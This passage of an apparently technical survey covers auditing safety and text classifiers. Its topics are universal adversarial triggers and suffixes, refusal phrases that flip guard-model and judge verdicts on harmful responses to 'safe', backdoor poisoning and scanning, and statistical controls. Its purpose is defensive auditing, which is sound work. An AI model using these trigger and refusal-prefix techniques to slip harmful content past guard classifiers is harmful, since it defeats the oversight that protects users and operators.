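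The searched triggers also tended to be words with high PMI with the target label. All ten contradiction triggers that Wallace and colleagues list were above the 97th percentile for that label, and "nobody" ranked first. The pattern was weaker for the entailment triggers, which mostly failed, and five of those ten were below the 90th percentile.

Word associations explained less in a second task, where a model picked the answer to a question out of a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues built twenty triggers per question type from high-PMI words. The best produced the chosen wrong answer for 20 to 29% of "who", "when" and "where" questions, compared with 34 to 43% for triggers found by search. On "why" questions, the rates were 0% and 32%.

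The gap was even wider for the classifier of unfair contract clauses. The words with the highest LMI had lowered its accuracy from 80% to about 60%, but when Xu and colleagues ran a gradient search with Wallace and colleagues' objective, accuracy fell to about 10%. They searched on one set of contracts and tested on another, so repeated clauses don't explain the drop. Longer triggers and triggers at the start of a clause worked better. An LMI ranking is computed without the model and doesn't account for trigger length, position or how words combine. A much stronger trigger may therefore exist even when the top-ranked words have little effect.

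A third approach needs neither gradients nor training data. The program draws candidate words at random, inserts them, and keeps those that lower the loss. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with other methods on one sentiment model.

| Source of the trigger | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91% | 89% |
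| Hand-picked word, repeated | 38% | 47% |
| Most frequent words in training reviews with the target label | 38% | 44% |
| Random candidates, kept by loss | 11% | 20% |
| Gradient search | 9% | 9% |

On positive reviews, random candidates did nearly as well as gradients. Most of the gain over a hand-picked word therefore seems to come from testing candidates on the model, regardless of how they are generated. However, Arockiaraj and colleagues did not exclude sentiment words. The gradient search returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", and a reader might well agree that a review with this opening is negative, so some of the lost accuracy may not reflect model error. They also measured accuracy on the development set instead of a separate test set, which may overstate how well the searches work.

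Finally, auditors can write readable candidates in advance, as Feng and colleagues did with their refusal phrases, or have a language model propose them, as in UNMASK. When a readable cue flips many inputs, its meaning suggests what the classifier has learned, which is much harder to infer from a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes". Testing a short list also reduces the chance of selecting a cue that worked by luck. But people think of only a few candidates, and the hand-picked word in the table left accuracy on positive reviews about four times as high as the gradient search did. If a list of cues flips few inputs, the auditor has learned something about those cues but little about the worst case.

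### Fluent triggers and triggers found without data

Some researchers have tried to find triggers that are both strong and readable. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Instead of swapping words, their program uses gradients to adjust the numbers so that the classifier's loss rises, and keeps them close to their starting values so that the phrase stays fluent. It repeats this from 256 starting points and picks a trigger that is both strong and fluent.

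Eight-word fluent triggers with no sentiment words lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 27%, and on negative ones from 83% to 9%. They were somewhat weaker than the triggers from Wallace and colleagues' method, which lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 16% and 3%. When people compared the triggers alone, they judged the fluent one more natural 78% of the time. Raters called 44% of whole texts with a fluent trigger natural, compared with 23% for Wallace and colleagues' method and 83% for unaltered texts.

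Fluent phrases have meaning, so adding one to an input may change the correct label. One of Song and colleagues' triggers for neutral sentence pairs begins "the man drowned in hospital". If this is put in front of "a man is playing a guitar", it isn't obvious that the correct label is still neutral. Arockiaraj and colleagues have a clearer case. They filtered candidates by part of speech and by how likely a language model found them, and obtained "irredeemably disgusting garbage", a fluent phrase that is itself a negative review.

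Another variant, *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021), needs no real inputs. It uses the gradient to build artificial texts that make the model as confident as possible of a given label, then runs the usual trigger search on them. The trigger found with 300 artificial texts lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, exactly as much as the one found with 900 real reviews. On inference, one word lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from about 91% to less than 0.6%. The sentiment result needs the usual caution because the trigger was "useless endurance useless", although Singla and colleagues say that they removed sentiment words.

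### Later evidence from language models

Most of these classifiers are small networks that predate current guard models, and each does a single task. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (December 2025), Soor, Ghosh and Sur tested three small language models that classify by comparing the probabilities of label words such as "yes" and "no". They looked for one suffix that would lower accuracy on five tasks at once, so their search was untargeted. At each position in the suffix, the search started with a mixture of all permitted tokens, which excluded label words. It then adjusted the mixture by gradient and chose the token with the largest share.

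The table gives the results of a four-token suffix on Qwen2-1.5B, the model on which they ran the search.

| Task | Accuracy, no examples in the prompt | Change with suffix | Accuracy, four examples in the prompt | Change with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | −0.17 | 0.76 | −0.30 |
| Inference | 0.83 | −0.06 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Paraphrase detection | 0.77 | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.37 |
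| Yes/no questions | 0.74 | −0.16 | 0.68 | −0.30 |
| Physical reasoning | 0.64 | −0.06 | 0.65 | −0.08 |

These drops are much smaller than those of 2019, though a suffix that has to work on five tasks is harder to find. On this model, the drops were larger on every task when the prompt included examples, although Soor and colleagues write that examples weaken the effect. The pattern was uneven on the other two models. With four examples, the changes for sentiment and yes/no questions are identical to three decimals at all three suffix lengths they tried, which may be a copying error.

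Soor and colleagues also tried to correct for label priors, meaning a model's tendency to favour a label such as "yes" whatever the input. They subtract the score that a label gets when the model receives only the words that introduce the answer. This baseline leaves out the suffix, so for a label with a single spelling it is a constant and can't affect which suffix is chosen. An auditor would also want to know whether the suffix pulls the model towards one label with no input at all, which this baseline doesn't test.

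A rerun of the 2019 method barely lowered accuracy in most settings, but this does not necessarily mean that newer models resist it. As described, the rerun replaced each token with the nearest one in embedding space, a variant that Wallace and colleagues had tried and dropped because it converged more slowly. In Arockiaraj and colleagues' comparison, a nearest-neighbour search left accuracy on positive reviews at 68%, compared with 9% for the standard method.

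Universal changes still work on some recent commercial systems. One example is a typed decision model, which answers a developer's question with probabilities instead of text. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports that one text per dataset flipped the model's answers on 43% of unseen documents, while a neutral note flipped none.

### Measuring a collapse

Researchers measure collapse in several ways, and the same result can look very different depending on which measure they use. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) defines two that are common in work on images. The fooling ratio is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. The targeted fooling ratio is the share of inputs that have the target label after the attack, including those that already had it.

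Suppose a classifier calls 550 of 1,000 inputs safe before a change and 930 after it, and no input moves from safe to unsafe.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Target-label share after the change (targeted fooling ratio) | 930 / 1,000 | 93% |
| Share of all inputs that changed label (fooling ratio) | 380 / 1,000 | 38% |
| Flip rate among inputs first called unsafe | 380 / 450 | 84% |

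The 93% overstates the effect of the change, since a change that did nothing would have scored 55%. The 38% is low partly because it includes the 550 inputs that were already labeled safe. The 84% measures how often the change turns an unsafe verdict into a safe one. If 50 of the 450 inputs labeled unsafe were harmless texts that the classifier had wrongly flagged, moving them to safe corrected an error, so the auditor should leave them out when measuring missed harm.

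To calculate a flip rate, the auditor has to record each input's label before and after the change, because some inputs may move the other way and the totals alone don't show this. Suppose 20 of the 550 safe inputs had become unsafe. Then 400 of the 450 unsafe inputs must have become safe to reach the same total of 930, which is a flip rate of 89%.

Published accuracy figures often give only a lower bound on how many inputs changed label. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%, so at least 66% of the correctly labelled reviews flipped (57.1/86.2). With more than two labels, or with inputs of mixed labels, accuracy doesn't show whether predictions collapsed onto one label. Soor and colleagues found three different suffixes that each lowered Phi-1.5's accuracy on paraphrase detection by 0.453. A complete collapse onto one label would produce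 identical drops, but they don't report how the predictions were distributed.

Where the classifier returns a score, the auditor can also measure how far each input moved, but the result depends on the scale. If the five scores in the word-count example are log-odds, which σ converts into probabilities, the added word lowers every text's score by exactly 3. In probabilities, the first text falls from 0.62 to 0.08 and the fifth from 0.98 to 0.75. The fifth text's drop is less than half as large only because its probability started closer to 1.

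## Whether a changed input keeps its correct label

A changed output is an error only if the correct label stayed the same. An auditor therefore has to relabel the changed inputs, or explain why the old labels still hold, before counting changed outputs as errors.

### Oversensitivity and excessive invariance

A classifier is oversensitive if its output moves when the correct label does not. It is excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the correct label moves. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write O(x) for the correct label of an input x, which in practice means the label people agree on. Let f(x) be the classifier's output, and let x* be a changed version of an input that the classifier got right. Then

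- oversensitivity: f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x);
- excessive invariance: f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x).

O can also return "no label", for instance when the task is to read digits and the image is a scribble. Such inputs count towards neither error.

The usual formal definition of an adversarial example does not require the changed input x* to have the same correct label as the original input x, or O(x*) = O(x). Researchers instead limit the size of the change and assume that a small change keeps the label.

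In an invented example, an auditor inserts a sentence into 900 harmful texts that a classifier had flagged, and the classifier then labels 720 of them "safe". But the sentence has made 400 of the texts harmless, so "safe" is now their correct label.

| Correct label after the change | Classifier switches to safe | Classifier stays at unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Still harmful (500 texts) | 340, oversensitive | 160, correct |
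| Now harmless (400 texts) | 380, correct | 20, excessively invariant |

The raw flip rate is 80% (720/900), but more than half of those flips are correct. The rate of oversensitivity is 68%, because the classifier flipped on 340 of the 500 texts that kept their correct label. If the auditor relabels only the 720 flips, she will find the 340 errors but can't calculate this rate, because she won't know how many texts kept their correct label. She will also miss the 20 errors of excessive invariance, where the correct label changed but the classifier's output didn't.

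Training a classifier to ignore small changes can reduce oversensitivity, but it can also make the classifier miss changes that reverse the correct label, as Tramèr and colleagues explain. Adding "don't" to a call for violence can reverse the label, while paraphrasing the whole call changes many words but not the label. A classifier that ignores changes as large as the paraphrase will therefore also ignore "don't", and one that ignores only changes smaller than "don't" may still react to the paraphrase.

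Measuring the size of a change with a distance that always puts texts with the same label closer together than texts with different labels would require solving the classification problem itself. Such a distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any text by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. An auditor's job is easier, because she only has to judge whether one change preserves the correct label on a limited set of inputs.

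Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. A proof guaranteed that one network would keep the correct label on 87% of test images as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within this limit to turn them into other digits. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The network agreed with the judges on 12% of the 50 images. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even when an edit had changed which digit the image showed.

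The same tension appears in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) attacked language inference models by swapping words for synonyms, which should keep the label, or by swapping one word for its antonym, which should change it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against BERT.

| Training | Synonym attacks (oversensitivity) | Antonym attacks (excessive invariance) |
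|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| Random synonym swaps | 11% | 63% |
| A different method using synonym attacks | 22% | 57% |
| Synonyms and antonyms together | 26–27% | 34–35% |

Training on random synonym swaps made antonym attacks more successful, but the third row shows that this isn't inevitable. The success rates also depend on assumed labels, and Chen and colleagues concede that a synonym can change the meaning, as when "the human race" becomes "the human competition".

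### Irrelevant sentences and refusals

Whether a change preserves the correct label depends on the written policy, and two policies can label even the same unchanged text differently. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) told most of the models they tested to call a response unsafe if it contains content that would be practically useful for the harmful purpose. The human annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) judged whether the chatbot had complied with the harmful request, and could mark instructions as harmful even if they would fail in practice. A bomb recipe that doesn't work could therefore be safe under the first policy and harmful under the second.

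Adding an irrelevant sentence to a harmful response doesn't change its label, whether the label depends on how useful the instructions are or on how far the chatbot complied. Feng and colleagues used a fact about a capital city as one of their controls and placed it before the first sentence of the response so that it couldn't garble a step. Annotators are unlikely to disagree about the label unless the added sentence is relevant to the text, such as a fact about Paris in a story set there.

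Adding a refusal phrase before the same harmful content also leaves the label unchanged under both policies. Zhou and colleagues' instructions explicitly classify a refusal followed by usable detail as unsafe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a five-level scale and counts level 3 (partial compliance with caveats or disclaimers) and above as harmful.

Zhou and colleagues separate insertions that only add tone, such as moralising, from those that add a claim, and they accept that a refusal changes what the message asserts. How much this matters depends on the harm. A recipe for poison works whatever comes before it, but readers are less likely to believe a false news story if the opening calls it untrue. Annotators could reasonably disagree about how to label that response, since anyone can cut off the opening and post the rest.

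When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a safety judge, adding a refusal flipped its verdict on 46% of the disinformation responses it had judged correctly, and on none of 17 malware responses. The added text also presented what followed as hypothetical, so the refusal may not account for the whole effect. Flips were common for disinformation, where the correct label is easier to dispute, so an auditor should relabel responses in such categories with particular care.

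### Many words typical of one class

Tasawong and colleagues tested guard models with words that are typical of one label in the training data. They appended up to 100 words typical of safe prompts to harmful prompts. They also built prompts entirely from words typical of harmful prompts, and expected a good classifier to label them safe. Feng and colleagues object that using many such words may change what a prompt means or add evidence that bears on the label.

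The objection is weak for the safe words, because they come after the harmful request and leave it intact. Many of them are question words, and a request for a threatening email is still harmful when a string of question words follows it. To change the label, the added words would have to form something like a retraction, which is unlikely when a program picks them at random.

This concern has more force for the prompts built from harmful words, which have no original text and so no original label to preserve. Tasawong and colleagues reason that a prompt made only of such words should be labeled safe, presumably because it contains no request. But an operator could just as sensibly want a person to review it, and under a policy that bans slurs in any context, a single slur would make it unsafe. Many of these prompts may be best left unlabeled. The experiment can still show that the classifier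 reacts to the words, but the number of errors depends on the policy.

Adding more words also makes the correct label more likely to change. If each added word had an independent 1% chance of changing the label, one word would change 1% of labels and 100 words would change about 63%. Tasawong and colleagues partly answered the objection by comparing their lists with random words. Random words clutter a prompt about as much as class-typical words, so the comparison tests whether clutter alone changes the classifier's output. It doesn't test whether the class-typical words added relevant evidence, because random words mostly lack such evidence.

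Feng and colleagues' own method uses a single refusal phrase, which is easier to defend because a reader can compare the phrase's meaning with the policy. The phrase's shortness alone doesn't show that the correct label is unchanged, since a single "don't" can reverse a label.

### Turning a request into a quotation or a report

Suppose a prompt reads "Write an insult about my classmate's weight". An auditor puts it in quotation marks and adds that the user's son received this message and that the user wants advice on talking to him. The original words remain, but under a policy based on what the user wants from the chatbot, the correct label changes to safe. A classifier that still labels the prompt "unsafe" is excessively invariant. Under a school's policy of sending every mention of bullying to a counsellor, the correct label stays the same.

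Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied replies that repeat a hateful or false claim in order to refute it. GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the mentions in replies to hate speech as uses. These errors carried over to moderation, where it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies whose mentions it had misclassified and 4.5% of the others. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

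A text can still be harmful when the harmful part is a quotation. The replies that Gligorić and colleagues studied shared on average only 3.4 consecutive words with the statement they answered, but if a response quotes a full set of instructions for a weapon, the reader can follow them as easily as if they were unquoted. A prompt that asks the chatbot for a fictional chemist's complete answer also requests the same content as a direct question. Annotators could reasonably disagree when the user's aim is unclear, as in a prompt that consists only of "a colleague asked me how to get past a car's immobiliser".

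### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The easiest safeguard is to leave the original text intact. Zhou and colleagues used a program to confirm that all 2,700 of their altered responses still contained the original byte for byte, and they argue that any change in the classifier's output is therefore provably an error. This follows only if the correct label depends only on the original response, and the quotation example shows that added words can change the label even when the rest of the text stays the same. Keeping the text intact does prevent the accidental damage that can occur when a language model rewrites it, as in UNMASK.

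An auditor can also forbid words that bear on the label. Wallace and colleagues removed sentiment words before searching for triggers against a sentiment classifier. But a phrase can bear on the label without containing any forbidden word, as Song and colleagues' trigger about a drowned man did in the inference task. Listing the relevant words is even harder for safety, where "this is a scene from my novel" may affect the correct label but contains no word about harm. The ban would also rule out some of the cues most worth testing, since an auditor who forbade refusal words could not have found the refusal shortcut. It therefore suits automatic searches better than tests of a suspected cue.

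Blind relabelling directly tests whether a changed text keeps its correct label. Annotators get the written policy and one version of each text, without knowing which texts the auditor changed or how the classifier labelled them. The auditor mixes in unchanged texts, as Tramèr and colleagues did with half of their images, and has people relabel the originals as well.

Relabelling the originals matters because published labels contain errors. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, two annotators relabelled 100 flips and 45 comparison items, and they confirmed 90 of the flips as errors, including all 44 on harmful responses. The ten unconfirmed flips were on responses labelled as refusals that contained usable harmful content, so the original label was wrong. This is good evidence for the labels on the harmful responses, but one of the researchers labelled all 145 items, and the independent annotator,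 who was blind to the hypothesis, saw only 40. A simple keyword rule also accounted for 51 of the 100 flips. Feng and colleagues kept the original harmful labels and report no relabelling. That is probably safe for practical instructions, but less safe where the harm depends on how a reader interprets the text.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three reasons people disagree about labels: careless or poorly trained labelling, an ambiguous policy, and a difference in values. Better training helps with carelessness, and clearer wording helps with ambiguity but often requires a choice between values. The annotation firm's labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a ten-question quiz, and a manual review of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. This shows that they applied the scale consistently, but not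 that another operator would choose the same scale.

Experts also disagree about labels. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether chatbot responses were therapeutically appropriate. *PluriHarms* (2026) argues for treating disagreement as information instead of averaging it away. An auditor can do this by comparing votes before and after a change. If all five annotators call the original harmful and only three say the same of the changed version, the majority label stays the same even though the change has affected how people judge the text.

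A second model can check far more texts than people can, but it may share the classifier's shortcut. Suppose adding a refusal phrase to harmful responses causes 100 wrong flips, and the checking model makes the same mistake on 60 of them. It will label those 60 responses harmless, so the auditor will discard them and report only 40 errors. The more strongly the two models share the shortcut, the fewer errors the auditor will report.

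In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 models two copies of the same response, one with an apology in front, and asked which was safer. The right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology almost every time, and Command R tended to choose the other one. Command R Plus nearly always reported a tie. A panel of models was more robust than a single one but still reacted to such additions. Agreement with people on ordinary responses doesn't rule out a bias toward apologies, because a model that only looks for apologies will agree with people most of the time if most safe responses in the test contain one.

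The checker may be one of the classifiers under audit. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) lists WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 among the models researchers use as safety judges, and Feng and colleagues found the refusal shortcut in both.

Better instructions can reduce a checking model's errors. With a general policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly switched its label to safe on 19.9% of the harmful responses that Zhou and colleagues had prefaced with a refusal. With shorter instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, it did so on 1.7%. But Zhou and colleagues designed all of their insertions to preserve the label, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model also ignores framing that should change it. A model that ignores all framing would do well on this test but misjudge the parent asking about a bullying message. Before relying on a checking model, an auditor should test it both on insertions that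 people agree change the label and on ones that don't.

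## Telling a shared shortcut from other causes of collapse

Suppose adding a phrase to harmful inputs changes a classifier's label from "harmful" to "safe" for a third of them, and annotators confirm that those inputs are still harmful. A shared shortcut is one possible cause of these errors, and the table lists seven others.

| Other explanation | How it could cause a collapse | Test |
|---|---|---|
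| Added length | The classifier cuts off long inputs, or the added text dilutes the harmful part | Insert a control of the same length |
| Position | The classifier gives most weight to the opening, whatever it contains | Put cue and control at the start, middle and end |
| Unusual text | Any odd string disrupts the classifier | Insert random or reordered words that are just as odd |
| Inputs near the threshold | A tiny change in score is enough to flip them | Compare inputs with different starting scores |
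| General bias towards one label | The classifier outputs "safe" whenever something disrupts it | Insert controls into harmful and harmless inputs |
| Chance selection | The trigger happened to suit the inputs used in the search | Measure again on held-out inputs |
| Planted backdoor | Someone trained the classifier to respond to a secret trigger | Scan for unusually small triggers and inspect the training data |

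Several of these can be true at once, so the useful question is usually how much of the effect remains after allowing for them.

### Control insertions

Inserted text can flip a label by pushing harmful content past the model's input limit. The BERT models that Ravuru and Srivastava trained accept at most 128 tokens, so inserting ten tokens at the start of a 125-token text cuts off the last seven. If those seven contained the harmful part, the label may flip regardless of what the ten tokens mean. Ten neutral tokens in the same place would have the same effect, so a cue that flips no more inputs than this neutral control is not evidence of a shortcut.

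Three attempts will flip a label by chance more often than one will. Feng and colleagues allowed for this by comparing their three refusal phrases with three controls. The controls are five or six words long, about the same length as the shortest refusal phrase but shorter than the other two, so length could still explain part of the difference. Length probably explains little of it, because the longest phrase flipped fewer of WildGuard's verdicts than a shorter one did.

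For some classifiers, the controls account for a good part of the effect. At least one refusal phrase flipped the verdict of GuardReasoner-8B, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, on 16.0% of the harmful responses, and at least one control did so on 5.7%. Reporting only the 16.0% would overstate the effect of refusal by about half.

A control can also bias the classifier. One of Feng and colleagues' controls states that the requested information follows, which suggests that the chatbot complied. This may push a classifier towards "harmful" and hide flips that another sentence would have caused. A fact about a capital city doesn't suggest compliance, but unlike a refusal, it is off-topic. No single control matches a cue in everything except the suspected feature, so it is better to use several that differ from the cue in different ways.

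To test whether position matters, the auditor moves both the cue and the control to different places in the text. If the cue flips the classifier's output in every position and the control never does, the classifier isn't just sensitive to how a text opens. Feng and colleagues moved their cues to the middle and end of responses, but they define a control rate only for the start, so the flips at the other positions lack a matched comparison.

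Triggers found by search can be nonsense, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", and these need nonsense controls. Three random words are a better control than a fluent sentence about Paris, which differs from the trigger in fluency as well as in whatever the classifier learned. The auditor can also reorder the trigger. If "fiennes zoning tapping" works equally well, the classifier is responding to the words, not their order.

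### A paired comparison

An auditor should insert the cue and the control into the same inputs and record the result for each input. In a hypothetical audit, a classifier had correctly flagged 360 harmful inputs.

| | Flips with control | Doesn't flip with control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with cue | 4 | 126 | 130 |
| Doesn't flip with cue | 4 | 226 | 230 |
| Total | 8 | 352 | 360 |

The flip rate is 36.1% with the cue (130/360) and 2.2% with the control (8/360). McNemar's test asks whether a gap like this could be luck. It ignores the 230 inputs on which cue and control had the same result, because they don't help to decide which of the two is stronger. That leaves 130 inputs that flipped with exactly one of them. If cue and control were equally strong, each of these would be a coin toss and about 65 would fall on either side. With b = 126 and c = 4, the statistic is

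(b − c)² / (b + c) = 122² / 130 ≈ 114.5.

If the cue and the control were equally strong, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and a value of 114.5 would practically never occur.

The statistic grows with the number of inputs, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Suppose 60 of 3,600 inputs flip only with the cue and 24 flip only with the control. The statistic is 15.4, which is still strong evidence of a difference, but the difference is one percentage point. The auditor should therefore report the gap itself, with a confidence interval. In the first example, the gap is 33.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29 to 39.

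The test also assumes that the inputs are independent. If the 360 inputs were 36 requests reworded ten times each, the evidence would be closer to that from 36 inputs. A high value shows only that this cue is stronger than this control. If the cue is a first-person apologetic refusal and the control is a fact about geography, the difference could come from the apology, the refusal or the first person.

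### Borderline inputs and default labels

A cue might flip many inputs only because the classifier was unsure about them. Suppose the same classifier returns an unsafe score between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5. The auditor can group the 360 inputs by their scores before the change.

| Unsafe score before | Inputs | Flipped by cue | Flipped by control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 40 | 30 (75%) | 7 (18%) |
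| 0.6 to 0.9 | 120 | 56 (47%) | 1 (1%) |
| Above 0.9 | 200 | 44 (22%) | 0 |

Nearly all of the control's flips were borderline cases, as expected from a small disturbance. The cue also flipped 22% of the inputs the classifier had been confident about, which nearness to the threshold can't explain. If 340 of the 360 inputs had been borderline, the same overall flip rate would have been much weaker evidence.

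An auditor who tests only harmful inputs can easily overlook a bias towards one label, because with two labels every flip goes to "safe", whatever caused it. Suppose random words flip 30% of harmful inputs to "safe" but only 1% of harmless inputs to "unsafe". The classifier then seems to fall back on "safe" whenever something disrupts it, and a cue that flips 36% of harmful inputs adds little to that effect. If random words instead flip 2% in each direction, a fallback can't explain the cue's 36%.

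### Triggers that worked by luck

Suppose each of 1,000 candidate triggers truly flips 5% of inputs, no more than a random insertion would, and the auditor tries each on 20 inputs. The number of flips for one candidate follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of at least four is

P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀³ C(20, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0159.

About 16 of the 1,000 candidates will therefore flip at least 20% of the search inputs by chance. If the candidates succeed independently, the best one has a 92% chance of flipping at least 25%. The candidates are all equally effective, and each would flip about 5% of new inputs.

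One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each candidate. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005 here. A candidate would then have to flip at least 7 of the 20 inputs to pass. This excludes nearly all candidates that would otherwise pass by chance, but a trigger that truly flips 20% of inputs would pass only 9% of the time.

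Testing candidates on held-out inputs works better than applying a strict test to the search inputs. The auditor can use the 20 search inputs as a rough filter, keep every candidate with at least four flips, and test the remaining 16 or so on 200 new inputs. With only 16 tests, the corrected significance level is about 0.003, and a candidate passes if it flips at least 20 of the 200. A trigger that truly flips 20% of inputs passes the filter 59% of the time and then almost certainly passes the second test. This procedure finds such a trigger more than six times as often as the strict test because it uses most of its data on the few candidates worth testing.

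The held-out inputs must differ in substance from the search inputs. If they are only rewordings, a trigger that happened to work on the originals will work on them too. The held-out inputs also lose their value once the auditor uses them to choose between triggers. Feng and colleagues largely avoided these problems by choosing refusal phrases for their frequency in the training data, not for how many labels they had flipped.

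### Backdoors planted in training

A backdoor is a hidden pattern that someone has trained into a model, so that adding a particular trigger to almost any input makes the model give it a label the attacker chose. The attacker can do this by adding the trigger to some training examples and changing their labels to the chosen one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats such poisoning as a deliberate way to create a spurious correlation, so a backdoor can be seen as a shortcut that somebody planted. The difference still matters to an auditor, because a planted shortcut means that someone tampered with the model and there may be other triggers.

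Ordinary validation can miss a backdoor. Liu and Zou (2026) point out in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* that a poisoned model can look fully functional if the trigger never appears in the validation set. An auditor therefore has to search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like.

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a way to do this for image classifiers. Let δ(t) be the size of the smallest change that sends all inputs from other labels to label t. In a clean model, this change has to overcome the real differences between the classes, so it should be fairly large for every label. If an attacker has planted a trigger T for label t, adding T is already enough, so δ(t) can't be larger than T. Attackers also keep triggers small to avoid notice. Hence

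δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i.

The scan searches for the smallest such change for each label in turn, then checks whether one of them is much smaller than the rest. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the check. MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median, and the anomaly index is

|smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD).

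Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and the smallest triggers for them cover 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 104, 105, 108 and 110 pixels. The median is 101 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 5, which becomes about 7.4 when multiplied by the standard constant 1.4826. The 20-pixel trigger is 81 pixels below the median, so its label has an index of 81 / 7.4, or about 11, and is a clear outlier.

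The check can't work on a classifier with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it, and that distance is the MAD. The index is then 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, whether the sizes are 99 and 100 or 1 and 100. Wang and colleagues assume that most labels have no backdoor, and with two labels there is no majority to compare with. An auditor could instead compare the sizes with those for similar classifiers trained on trusted data.

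Even a clear outlier isn't proof that anyone planted it. Wallace and colleagues trained their inference models on ordinary data, and the single word "nobody" still moved 99% of entailment pairs to "contradiction". *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already there. It gives the example of antlers, which make image models more likely to label pictures of other things as deer. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also warns that a detector may mistake a clean model's own weaknesses for a backdoor.

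*EX-RAY* (2021) tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones by finding the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes the original class from the target class. If the trigger uses those features, as antlers presumably would for deer, it is probably natural, and otherwise the method treats it as planted. This removed 78 to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but raised the share of missed backdoors by up to 30%. The method's assumption is a poor fit for auditing safety classifiers, because a classifier can learn to depend on a refusal phrase without any attacker, even though such a phrase shouldn't distinguish harmful from harmless text.

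The training data are more informative, if the auditor can get them. After the kind of poisoning described above, examples with the trigger have wrong labels, whereas an accidental shortcut can arise from correct labels alone, since most refusals are harmless. But an attacker could also plant a trigger by adding many correctly labelled examples that contain it, and the auditor could then identify the attack only by tracing where those examples came from.

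An auditor without access to the data or the model's internals can still study the model's answers. Liu and Zou prompt a language model acting as a classifier to give a label and a short rationale, then measure how many of the rationale's words come from the input. They flag inputs where the overlap is unusually low for that label compared with 256 clean examples. This method outperformed the other detectors they tried on four kinds of attack, although attackers who also trained the model to give convincing rationales could still evade it. A flagged input would need investigation, because low overlap doesn't show how the model reached its label.

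### Varying and removing the suspected feature

If a classifier relies on a feature, more of the feature should usually have a larger effect. Auditors can test this dose-response relationship with a series of cues, from a fragment to a full statement, as Feng and colleagues did with refusals. Longer cues also contain more words, so each cue needs a control of the same length. If the effect rises across the cues but stays flat across the controls, length and general disruption are unlikely explanations. But a rising effect doesn't make the feature a shortcut, because a good sentiment classifier should also give a more negative score with each added "dreadful".

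In a removal test, the auditor starts with texts that already contain the feature, removes it, and measures how much the score changes. Because the original texts are natural, an odd insertion is a less likely explanation for the result.

Insertion and removal can give different results because insertion tests whether adding the feature can push a text towards a label, while removal tests whether the label depends on the feature given the rest of the text. In a long film review, "excellent" may be one of a dozen signs that the reviewer liked the film, so removing it changes almost nothing. Adding the same word several times to a short review might still flip the label.

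### How UNMASK tests for reliance

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK combines several of these tests and ends with removal. On natural language inference, it worked as follows.

1. GPT-4o received 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a one-line program, for instance one that returns true when the second sentence has over 1.5 times as many words as the first. This gave 625 candidates.
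2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each program matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote those that didn't. After the removal of duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
3. On 70% of the examples, Fisher's exact test measured whether each pattern was associated with each label. The test gives the probability of counts at least this uneven if pattern and label were unrelated.
4. Patterns that passed had to pass again on the remaining 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava then kept the ten that scored best on strength of association, coverage and precision.
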